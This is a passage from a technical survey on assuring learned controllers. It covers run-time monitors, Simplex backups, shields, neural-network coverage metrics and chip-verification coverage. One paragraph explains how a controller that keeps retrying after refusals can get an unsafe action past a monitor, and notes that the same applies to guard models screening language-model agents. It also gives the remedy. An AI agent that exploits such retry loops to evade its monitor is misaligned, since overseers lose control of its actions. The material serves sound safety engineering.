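With a 10% change, reusing the old proof slowed verification for four of the five networks, because its splits no longer suited the new network. The team considers even the 2% change larger overall than a typical quantization, pruning or fine-tuning. This suggests that reuse could still help after light fine-tuning, but the main experiments used quantized networks, not networks that developers had retrained to behave differently.

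Most later work checks several properties of one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of on and off units that a verifier has found impossible, and reuses them when the next query covers a narrower version of the same problem. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The stored combinations may not remain valid for a retrained network, because new weights can make an impossible combination possible.

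Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when templates are worth using. If a template sits after layer *k* of an *L*-layer network and a share ρ of the queries fit inside it, the saving is roughly

ρ(*L* − *k*)/*L*

minus the cost of building templates and comparing queries with them. With seven layers, a template after the third and 80% of queries fitting, the saving is at most 46%. Templates near the end of a network fit more queries but leave less work to skip.

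In experiments by Das and colleagues, the existing template approach was up to 1.91 times faster than using no templates, but up to 14% slower when few queries fitted the templates. Templates worked best on networks trained to be easier to verify, and poorly on many ordinary ones. The team's tool, FastCert, first tests 200 sample queries and then uses templates only where they seem likely to help. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the existing approach.

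These savings are useful, but they would not make it practical to verify a network that is currently far too large, and they shrink as the new network differs more from the old one. In the VerSAILLE method of Teuber and colleagues, developers instead reuse a proof about a safe control envelope and the physics. That proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it stays valid however much retraining changes them. Developers can retrain a cruise controller to drive more smoothly or use less fuel, and then check only that its decisions stay inside the envelope. If the controller keeps learning while in use, they would have to repeat that check after every update.

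## Run-time monitors around a controller that may change

A monitor watches a controller while it runs and can override it. If engineers prove that the monitor always takes over early enough, they don't have to prove anything about the controller. Because the monitor checks each action as it happens, it can protect a system even if the controller changes while it runs. By contrast, developers must repeat the envelope check of Teuber and colleagues for every new version of the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents run-time monitoring as a practical complement to proof, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

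### Assertions built into the chip

Chip engineers write assertions mainly for use before manufacture, but they can also build them into the circuit. The arbiter's assertion would need only its two-flop counter and a few gates to raise an alarm.

Ordinary assertion languages do not translate directly into gates, so engineers use a conversion tool. *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes how to measure the checkers' effect on clock speed, power and area by generating the gates for the design with and without them and comparing the results. Building in every assertion would usually violate the chip's limits on all three, so engineers have to choose which assertions to include.

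*Assertion Checkers in Verification, Silicon Debug and In-Field Diagnosis* (Boule, Chenard and Zilic) uses such circuits to find faults in newly manufactured chips. *Reusing Assertion Properties as Hardware Checkers* (Chuah, Appold and Leinmueller) keeps them running in the finished product, where they can catch rare bugs that verification missed.

When the arbiter's alarm goes off, the grant is already late, so the chip also needs a way to recover. Chips can often reset a block or repeat an operation, but a car cannot repeat the last second of driving, so its monitor has to act before the violation.

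### When to take over from the controller

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its brakes slow it by *b* metres per second every second, and they take effect *t* seconds after the monitor decides to use them. The monitor must take over when the distance *d* falls to

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At speed *v*, the car covers *vt* in the time *t* before the brakes act, then *v*²/(2*b*) while braking to a stop at deceleration *b*. At 20 m/s, with *b* = 5 m/s² and *t* = 0.5 seconds, these distances are 10 and 40 metres, so the monitor takes over at 50 metres.

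While the car brakes, *d* and *v*²/(2*b*) shrink by the same amount, so the condition *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) is an inductive invariant of the braking car. This condition guarantees that the car stops in time. The proof involves the brakes and the laws of motion but not the network.

The formula assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act and that the monitor checks continuously. Other assumptions give larger distances:

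| Assumption | Take over at |
|---|---|
| Car holds 20 m/s until the brakes act | 50 m |
| Controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes act | 57 m |
| The same, and the monitor checks only every 0.1 s | 60 m |
| Car holds 20 m/s, but a wet road halves the braking | 90 m |

If the engineers assume a dry road but the road is wet, the monitor still brakes only when the car is 50 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 14 m/s.

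### Simplex: a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture generalises this example. Lui Sha and others developed it in the 1990s, originally to let engineers try out new control software on a running system. It has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple backup that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that chooses between them.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working examples. In one, a network with 769 parameters balances a rod at the end of a motor-driven arm. The backup is a standard linear controller. The monitor reads four numbers, *x*, which are the angles of the arm and rod and how fast each is changing, and computes an instability index:

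index = *x*ᵀ*Px*

The team chose the matrix *P* so that the backup can recover from any state with an index below 1. The set of these states is an estimate of the backup's region of attraction. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 or when the network's output is late. It switches back only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

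The monitor computed the index in less than half a microsecond, while the network took up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available to produce an answer. When an experimenter pushed the rod hard, the backup took over, brought the rod close to upright and returned control to the network.

This is not a full guarantee. The monitor checks the current state, so one very bad action could carry the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues explain that the monitor should check a predicted state instead, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the estimated region was conservative. They never saw this failure in their experiments. They also checked the region by simulating states on its boundary, with 5% variations in the physical parameters. They found no state from which the backup failed, but sampling cannot prove that none exists.

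Their other example is a small rover that drives along a corridor. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles, and the monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as an obstacle gets closer. If an obstacle is in the innermost zone, the monitor stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. When the team drove the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. These were demonstrations, and they did not measure how often the rover collides or stops needlessly.

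In a more recent study, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the monitor can choose among several backups. The team tested this on path-following mobile robots. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitating examples.

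Simplex is also used outside robotics. *GURU* (2026) lists applications in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. Hollander describes a typical autonomous vehicle as a learned part that does most of the driving, plus a monitor and backup made of hand-written rules. Process plants have separate safety systems that shut the plant down when it leaves safe limits. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks for these systems. A plant could still use a network for ordinary control and leave protection to a conventional system.

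### Shields built from a written property

Engineers design a Simplex monitor by hand for each system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues generate one automatically and call it a shield (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). They developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error and, without a shield, would have to make dangerous mistakes to learn to avoid them.

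The program that builds the shield needs a safety property in temporal logic and a coarse, finite model of the environment. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for three seconds to limit wear. The controller has to learn which water levels use the least energy.

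The program treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment:

1. Combine the state of the property (such as how long the valve has been open) with the state of the environment model (the water level). The tank gives 602 combined states.
2. Mark every state that violates the property as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if the environment can behave in a way that makes every available action lead to a lost state. Repeat until no new states are lost.
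4. While the system runs, permit only actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99. It forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before the valve may open again. Both limits were computed automatically.

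A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Replacement also works with a controller that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never violates the property as long as the environment model covers everything that happens. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

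If the tank leaks, the level may fall faster than the model allows. The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any state reached after such a mismatch as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. A practical system should instead treat the mismatch as an alarm and switch to a backup.

In a simulated car, the unshielded controller was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface, and this did not lower the score. The shields for the car, the tank and two grid mazes each took about two seconds or less to build.

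These were all small simulated tasks with environment models that were easy to write. Later research relaxes the need for a fixed and certain model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses proofs with adjustable parameters, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees for environments with random outcomes.

### Keeping the tables where the network is unproved

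The ACAS Xu networks allow a different kind of backup, because the tables they replace still exist. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) proposes storing only the parts of the tables where the networks' outputs might differ from them, which would preserve most of the memory savings.

Before flight, engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, a network verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if the table gives all of them too:

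advisories of the network ⊆ advisories of the table

In flight, a small program finds the box that contains the current encounter. If the box passed, the system uses the network. Otherwise, it looks up the stored part of the table.

Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 boxes for each of three network designs. Bound propagation took about a quarter of an hour per design, and exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not decide. For the original network design, the list of failed boxes was 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13%. The team also trained networks to fit the table as closely as possible, and these failed on only about 170 boxes.

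The result guarantees agreement with the tables but not collision avoidance, so any mistake in the tables carries over. The analysis also fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second because the team considered these speeds the worst case most of the time. Covering all speeds in the table would take about 37 million boxes.

Unlike a Simplex monitor, this design depends on the network's exact weights. Retraining could create new disagreements in boxes that had passed, so engineers would have to repeat more than two days of checking. The design is therefore unsuitable for a controller that keeps learning in flight.

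### Controllers that adapt in use

The guarantee in the braking example depends on distance, speed, the brakes and the reaction time, so it stays the same if developers retrain the network every night or let it learn while the car drives. A monitor of this kind allows the controller to change, as long as the monitor and the backup stay fixed.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this works. Their monitor computes a set of permitted actions at each step. If the controller's choice is in the set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the backup takes over. The probability of a violation during a run is then at most

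Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the monitor considers possible. Each ε is the probability that the monitor's calculation goes wrong at that step, which is zero if the calculation is exact and involves no random sampling. η is the probability that the backup's own guarantee fails. No term refers to the controller, so the bound holds even if someone replaces it mid-run with one designed to cause harm.

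The conditions for this result are easy to break by accident. Suppose a monitor tests one proposed action at a time and accepts unsafe ones 5% of the time. If the controller can try again after each refusal, and the errors are independent, the probability of accepting at least one unsafe action is 40% for ten unsafe proposals and 92% for fifty. The same problem applies to guard models, which screen the actions of language-model agents, if an agent can keep trying. The solution is to control the probability that the permitted set contains any unsafe action.

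Another mistake is to skip the check when the controller reports high confidence, since a retrained controller may report high confidence all the time. The controller must also have no way to reach the motors or brakes except through the monitor. Nesti and colleagues enforce this by running the network and the monitor in separate virtual machines and connecting only the monitor's machine to the motors.

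The rover's monitor still depends on the network's top speed. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious limits at the sides would have caused many needless stops, so the team made the side zones smaller. They considered this safe because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. A retrained network with a higher top speed would invalidate that argument. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more but still finished the course, with the monitor repeatedly limiting its speed, which is reassuring, though one successful run is much weaker evidence than a proof.

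The controller can also undermine the backup physically. A controller that learns to brake late and hard may overheat the brakes, and then the car can't decelerate as fast as the proof assumes. Wan and colleagues' result rules this out by requiring η to hold whatever the controller does, but engineers have to make sure that η holds.

Adaptation can also make a controller more dependent on its monitor. When a shield replaces unsafe actions, developers can reward the controller for the result of the replacement. Training then does not discourage unsafe choices, because they never have bad consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalising each replaced action, but this does not guarantee that the final controller avoids unsafe choices either. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

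### What monitors cost

A cautious monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong. At 20 m/s, a two-second gap between cars is 40 metres, so a monitor that treats the car ahead as stationary would brake constantly in ordinary traffic. If the monitor instead assumes that the car ahead will brake no harder than the car behind, a gap of 10 metres is enough at equal speeds. But that assumption fails if the car ahead hits something and stops almost at once. Better engineering can shorten the reaction time, but it cannot remove the choice between needless braking and a riskier assumption.

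Jäger and colleagues point out that the quality of the backup also limits a Simplex system, which can give its main controller only as much freedom as the backup's proven region allows. A safety filter adjusts each action slightly instead of handing over control, but they note that filters can make the system chatter, or switch back and forth rapidly. The pendulum's monitor avoids chattering by waiting for an index below 0.1 before reconnecting the network. That region has only 1% of the volume of the full recovery region, so the network may stay disconnected long after the danger has passed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes some information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

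Shields can also affect what a controller learns. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' mazes, the controller found the best route only when it could offer the shield three actions ranked by preference and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. The other shielded versions settled on worse routes.

Finding a backup controller can also be difficult. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that one existing method needs a Lyapunov function for the main controller, which is hard to find when that controller is learned. It would also make the guarantee depend on the learned controller again.

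A monitor cannot react to something its sensors miss. The rover's network and monitor both use distances from the same laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could mislead both at once. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for two situations that require different decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose fog makes it hard for a monitor to tell whether the road ahead is clear or blocked, and the monitor permits full speed on a blocked road at most 1% of the time. If the sensor readings are identical in the two cases, it will forbid full speed on a clear road at least 99% of the time. If the readings differ by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap), it will still do so at least 49% of the time. No algorithm can lower these minimums without better sensors.

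A second copy of the same software doesn't protect against design faults, since both copies fail together. *GURU* reports that such faults are the main concern about shared failures in digital control systems at nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the same principle to perception by using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to make the same mistake.

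Every monitor needs a safe backup to switch to. A rover in a corridor can stop, but a stopped car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Hollander's delivery robot endangered a wheelchair user by standing still. When stopping is unsafe or impossible, the backup has to do part of the controller's job, such as steering to the hard shoulder or landing the aircraft. It then needs its own perception and planning, which make it harder to prove safe.

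## Structural coverage: counting which neurons were exercised

Chip engineers check designs mostly by simulation, and one way they judge whether they have simulated enough is structural coverage, the share of a design's internal parts that the tests have exercised. Since 2017, researchers have applied the idea to neural networks by counting exercised neurons instead of exercised lines of RTL. The idea is attractive because the count requires no specification or model of the world, and it works on networks far too large to verify.

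### What an unexercised line means

Simulation tools generate the list of parts from the RTL itself, so structural coverage takes engineers little effort to set up. Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, list several kinds, including these:

- Line (or statement) coverage is the share of lines that ran at least once.
- Branch coverage records whether each "if" went both ways.
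- Toggle coverage records whether each bit changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.
- Condition coverage records whether each part of a compound condition was both true and false.

Software testers use the same measures, apart from toggle coverage.

A gap in coverage is useful because it means either that the tests missed something or that the design contains logic nobody needs. Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026), in *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification*, had an agent based on GPT-5.2 write tests for 19 designs of up to 8,580 lines. On the six hardest, coverage levelled off at 96% to 99%. An expert checked the causes of the remaining gaps. About 92% were missing tests, mostly for long sequences of steps the agent had failed to set up. About 7% were places no practical test could reach, such as wires fixed at a constant value and leftover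 code.

Full coverage doesn't mean that a design is correct. Suppose an arbiter contains this logic:

```
if (req && !busy) gnt <= 1;
else              gnt <= 0;
```

In the tests, some requests arrive while the connection is busy, and every component holds its request until it gets a grant. These tests run both lines, make each condition both true and false, and toggle every signal, and no check fails. But a component that holds its request for just one cycle while the connection is busy never gets a grant, because the arbiter doesn't store the request. The tool can't report the missing storage as an unexercised line, since nobody wrote a line for it. Bennett and Eder stress that full structural and functional coverage together do not guarantee a bug-free design.

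For its most critical software, aviation uses a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car should brake if an obstacle is near or the driver presses the pedal, but only while it is moving. Four tests are enough, in a pattern that Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use for a similar formula:

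| Test | Obstacle near | Pedal pressed | Car moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the obstacle, tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal, and tests 1 and 4 only in the motion. The outcome changes each time. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full condition coverage, but they would not show which condition mattered.

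### From lines to neurons

Line coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights and nearly every input runs the same lines of code. Those lines only multiply, add and apply functions such as the ReLU. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested.

They therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold *t*:

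neuron coverage = (neurons with output above *t* for some test input) / (all neurons)

The random input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, but this figure depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same outputs produce 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

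Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that alters an input step by step to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so the tool can look for errors without a specification. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left in a picture of a road, but steered right and into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

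An on/off count ignores how strongly a neuron responds. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses the training data to find each neuron's lowest and highest output. Its *k*-multisection coverage divides this range into *k* equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions reached below and above the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-*k* neuron coverage counts the neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer at least once.

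To show that these measures respond to faults, Ma and colleagues expanded a standard test set with adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly to fool the network. For one small digit classifier, this raised coverage with 10,000 sections from 39.7% to as much as 52.3%. However, it also doubled the test set of 10,000 pictures, and adding 10,000 ordinary pictures would probably have filled some new sections too.

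Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks. Their sign-sign coverage considers pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two inputs cover a pair if both neurons change their on/off state between one input and the other, while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer keeps its state. This is meant to show that the first neuron independently affects the second.

One of their own examples shows that it may not. A neuron in the later layer computes 2*h*₁ − 7*h*₂ + *h*₃ from the outputs of three earlier ones:

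| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 (on) |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 (off) |

The first neuron and the later one both switch off, and the pair counts as covered. But the later neuron switches off because *h*₂ rises from 0 to 2. If *h*₁ had stayed at 0.4, the result would still have been −13.2. The second neuron counts as unchanged because the definition treats a value of exactly 0 before the ReLU as on, as it would any small positive starting value of *h*₂. A neuron that stays on can have a much larger effect than before, whereas a condition that stays true in a Boolean decision always has the same effect. Sun and colleagues add three further measures, partly to account for changes in value.

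### Full coverage that misses the fault

The two-unit network for the absolute value of *x*, used earlier to explain bounds, shows that tests can activate every neuron and still miss a fault. If *x* ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is *y* ≤ 0.9, one input in ten violates it. The input 0.5 activates *h*₁ and −0.5 activates *h*₂, so neuron coverage is 100%, but both give *y* = 0.5 and the tests pass. A single test at 0.95 activates only one unit but finds the fault.

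Full coverage can be almost as easy to reach on larger networks as on smaller ones. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and reports that this left failures in unusual cases undetected.

Finer sections solve the problem in the two-unit network. With ten sections per unit, full coverage needs an input that brings *h*₁ to between 0.9 and 1, and almost any such input violates the property. But faults can also depend on combinations. Take a second network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

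*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The property is *y* ≤ 1.5. The ten inputs (0.05, 0.95), (0.15, 0.85) and so on to (0.95, 0.05) reach all ten sections of both hidden units, and all give *y* = 1. But one in eight possible inputs violates the property, so ten random inputs would find a violation about three times in four. Tests chosen for coverage can therefore be worse than random tests. Counting combinations of sections would expose this fault, but the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 10³⁰⁰ such combinations.

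### Whether coverage tracks faults in practice

Early studies that used coverage to guide testing found many faults, but coverage may not have been the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary experiment in which adversarial inputs were almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural images were very sparse there. If so, a program that searches for adversarial inputs will succeed with or without a coverage target. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the hope that testing and retraining a network for high coverage would make it more robust.

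Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test. To two standard methods for generating adversarial inputs, they added a term that rewards more even activity within each layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks that recognise digits, classify small pictures or steer a car. They then compared each suite's coverage with three other measures: how many attacks succeeded, how natural the pictures looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes.

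| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking inputs | 1 | 44 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 | 21 |

This is strong evidence against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to grade tests chosen for other reasons, because a search with two goals may well do worse at either. Harel-Canada and colleagues also count only successful attacks as faults, although an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies would matter just as much to a user. They warn that their result concerns correlation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

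### Measuring whole layers

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) attribute the problems with neuron coverage to measuring neurons individually. They argue that a measure should describe the distribution of the whole layer's outputs, because the outputs of neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together. They also want the measure to use exact outputs, without manually set thresholds.

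Their measure, neural coverage (NLC), starts from the variance of each neuron's output over the test inputs. For each pair of neurons it adds the covariance, which is large when the two vary together. The score of a layer with *m* neurons is the average size of all *m*² entries:

score = (1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)|

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Yuan and colleagues ran one experiment on a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. They shuffled the words of 100 real reviews to make 17,500 dummy ones, the same number as in the real test set. They reasoned that a good measure should rise more for the real reviews. With 100 sections per neuron, *k*-multisection coverage rose by 1.92 percentage points for the real reviews and by 2.99 for the shuffled ones. NLC rose by 1,280 for the real reviews and by 11 for the shuffled ones.

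Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question this way of judging a measure. Yuan and colleagues had similarly made dummy pictures by adding noise to 100 originals. These look like copies to a person, but a network may respond to them in varied ways. The objection seems to apply to the shuffled reviews too, since they are unlike anything in the training data.

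Another assumption was that 10,000 ordinary pictures should score higher than 1,000 slightly altered ones that the network still classifies correctly. Kim and colleagues tested the idea behind this assumption on 101 deliberately damaged networks, much as chip engineers damage a design to see whether an assertion fails. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 of the damaged networks and a set of altered pictures exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that altered pictures are not necessarily the weaker test.

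Their more basic objection is that adding a test can lower the score. In the absolute-value network, the inputs 1 and −1 give a layer score of 0.25, and adding the input 0 reduces it to 0.17. If the property were *y* ≥ 0.1, only 0 of these three inputs would reveal the fault. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by updating the score only when it increases, but then an input like 0 adds nothing to the score, and the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest, depending on the network and the pictures.

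They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, which defeats the purpose of measuring all the layers. The score also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues reply that they never meant it to work like a percentage, and that developers should just try to raise it. That may be reasonable for a program that searches for new tests, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether a controller is ready to use.

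Counting is even harder for large language models. A language model runs each neuron once for every token (a word or part of a word), so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each neuron 1,000 chances to pass a threshold. Many of these models also replace the ReLU with smooth functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so whether a neuron counts as active depends almost entirely on the threshold. The agent that Patel and colleagues studied avoids the problem because its language model writes the tests, and the chip design under test has lines and branches that a tool can count.

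### Why a neuron is not like a branch

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage may not predict fault finding very well either. Its main value in critical systems comes from traceability, which means linking each part of a design to the requirement it serves. An engineer who finds an unexercised branch can look for the requirement it serves. If there is one, a test is missing; otherwise, the specification is incomplete or the branch should not be there.

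An engineer who learns that neuron 31 in layer 4 never passed its threshold cannot look up what the neuron is for, because its weights came from training and nobody chose a purpose for it. Pei and colleagues explain neuron coverage with a drawing in which neurons detect features such as "nose" and "red", but they add that people cannot always match a neuron to such a task. A search program may find an input that activates neuron 31, but the input may be a picture that no camera could take. Even if the input is realistic, no requirement specifies what the network should do with it.

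Interpretability research could in principle explain what each neuron is for, but complete explanations of trained networks have proved hard to find. Structural analysis can already identify the equivalent of dead code, though. If bound propagation proves that a ReLU stays off for every allowed input, developers can delete it without changing the network's behaviour on those inputs. The remaining units still have no requirements attached to them.

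### What aviation asks for

Aviation rules use structural coverage to support traceability. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. The standard requires MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic, branch coverage at the next level of severity down, and line coverage at the level below that. Developers must explain any code the tests miss. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement, code that should be removed, or code deliberately disabled in this version.

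DO-254, the counterpart for electronic hardware, calls for extra evidence for the most critical functions. Accepted methods include formal methods and elemental analysis, which checks whether requirements-based tests exercise each element of the design. Ma and colleagues cite a similar European standard for spaceflight that requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels.

A neural network could technically satisfy such a rule with very little testing. The program that runs it is ordinary software, and Pei and colleagues found that one input may execute all of it. Full coverage of that program is still useful because it can expose unexplained code around the network, but it provides no evidence about the weights.

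Some researchers hoped that measures designed for networks would fill the gap. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports six of these measures, including the version of MC/DC for networks, and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft taxi. Given the evidence above, a high score from such a tool would be a poor basis for approving an aircraft.

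The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) emphasizes data instead. Its 2024 guidance describes "learning assurance", in which developers define the network's operating conditions, show that the training and test data fully represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new data and stays stable under small changes. Developers can then trace requirements to data, even though they cannot trace them to neurons.

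SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. That November, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. Under an approach like EASA's, a developer can claim that the data are complete only by comparing them with a list of the situations that matter, and people have to write that list.

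## Scenario coverage: counting which situations were simulated

Before they start testing, chip engineers write a verification plan that sets out what to check, which situations the tests must reach and how to measure progress. Each situation becomes one or more bins, and functional coverage is the share of bins that the tests have hit. For vehicles and robots, engineers usually call this scenario coverage. Unlike structural coverage, it can reveal a missing function, because the bins come from people's ideas about what the design will face and not from the design itself.

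### The simulation loop

Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016) explains the method with an arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. The unit has 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, and the engineers can test only a million. If they pick the numbers uniformly at random, the chance that the first number is zero in any of those tests is only about 1 in 4,300, although zero is an obvious place for a bug. They define bins for zero, for the largest and smallest numbers, and for small and large numbers of either sign, and combine these with the four operations. If the unit multiplies numbers below 64 with a lookup table and larger ones with a slower circuit, they also add bins for 63, 64 and 65.

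The work then goes round in a loop:

1. A generator draws tests at random from those that the written constraints allow. This is constrained-random simulation.
2. A driver turns each test into the signals that the design receives.
3. A checker compares the design's behaviour with the specification.
4. A coverage collector records which bins the run hit.
5. Engineers study the empty bins, then change the constraints, write special tests or correct the plan, and start again.

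Engineers reach coverage closure when the tests have hit every bin the plan requires. Borowczak says in the university lecture *Coverage & The Road Ahead* that a design at a large chip company typically needs 100% code coverage and at least 98% functional coverage before tape-out.

Many bins come from crosses, which combine two or more conditions. If a circuit has a state machine with five states and a buffer that can be full or not full, the cross has ten bins. Some may be very hard to reach because whatever fills the buffer may also keep the state machine out of certain states. To find patterns in the gaps, engineers look at a few conditions at a time. In an example from another lecture, *Coverage Part III*, tests ran a floating-point addition 12,321 times but reached only 127 of its 136 combinations.

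One hit per bin is rarely enough, because a bin such as "small negative number" covers many values and a bug may affect only some of them. The tests should hit each bin repeatedly with different values.

### The last unreached bins

Coverage rises quickly at first and then levels off. *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure* (Liu, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies this final stage on two blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. After thousands of ordinary random runs, 44 bins were still empty in the block that performs AES encryption and 202 in the block that supplies random numbers.

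The team traced each empty bin back through the circuit to find which of the test generator's settings could affect it. They then compared three ways to run 20 more simulations. The first continued as before, and the second drew random values for only the relevant settings. The third used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a simple predictive model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test.

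| | AES block | Random-number block |
|---|---|---|
| Bins in the plan | 271 | 2,277 |
| Bins hit by ordinary simulation | 227 in 3,000 runs | 2,075 in 10,000 runs |
| New bins from 20 more ordinary runs | 1 | 13 |
| New bins from 20 random runs on relevant settings | 3 | 21 |
| New bins from 20 optimised runs | 14 | 42 |

After the optimised runs, the team used a model checker to determine whether any run could reach each remaining bin. It proved that 2 bins in the AES block and 10 in the other block were unreachable. The team took a bin off the list only if the proof was complete, not if the tool ran out of time or searched only a limited number of steps. This matters because engineers under deadline pressure have an incentive to declare a hard-to-reach bin unreachable.

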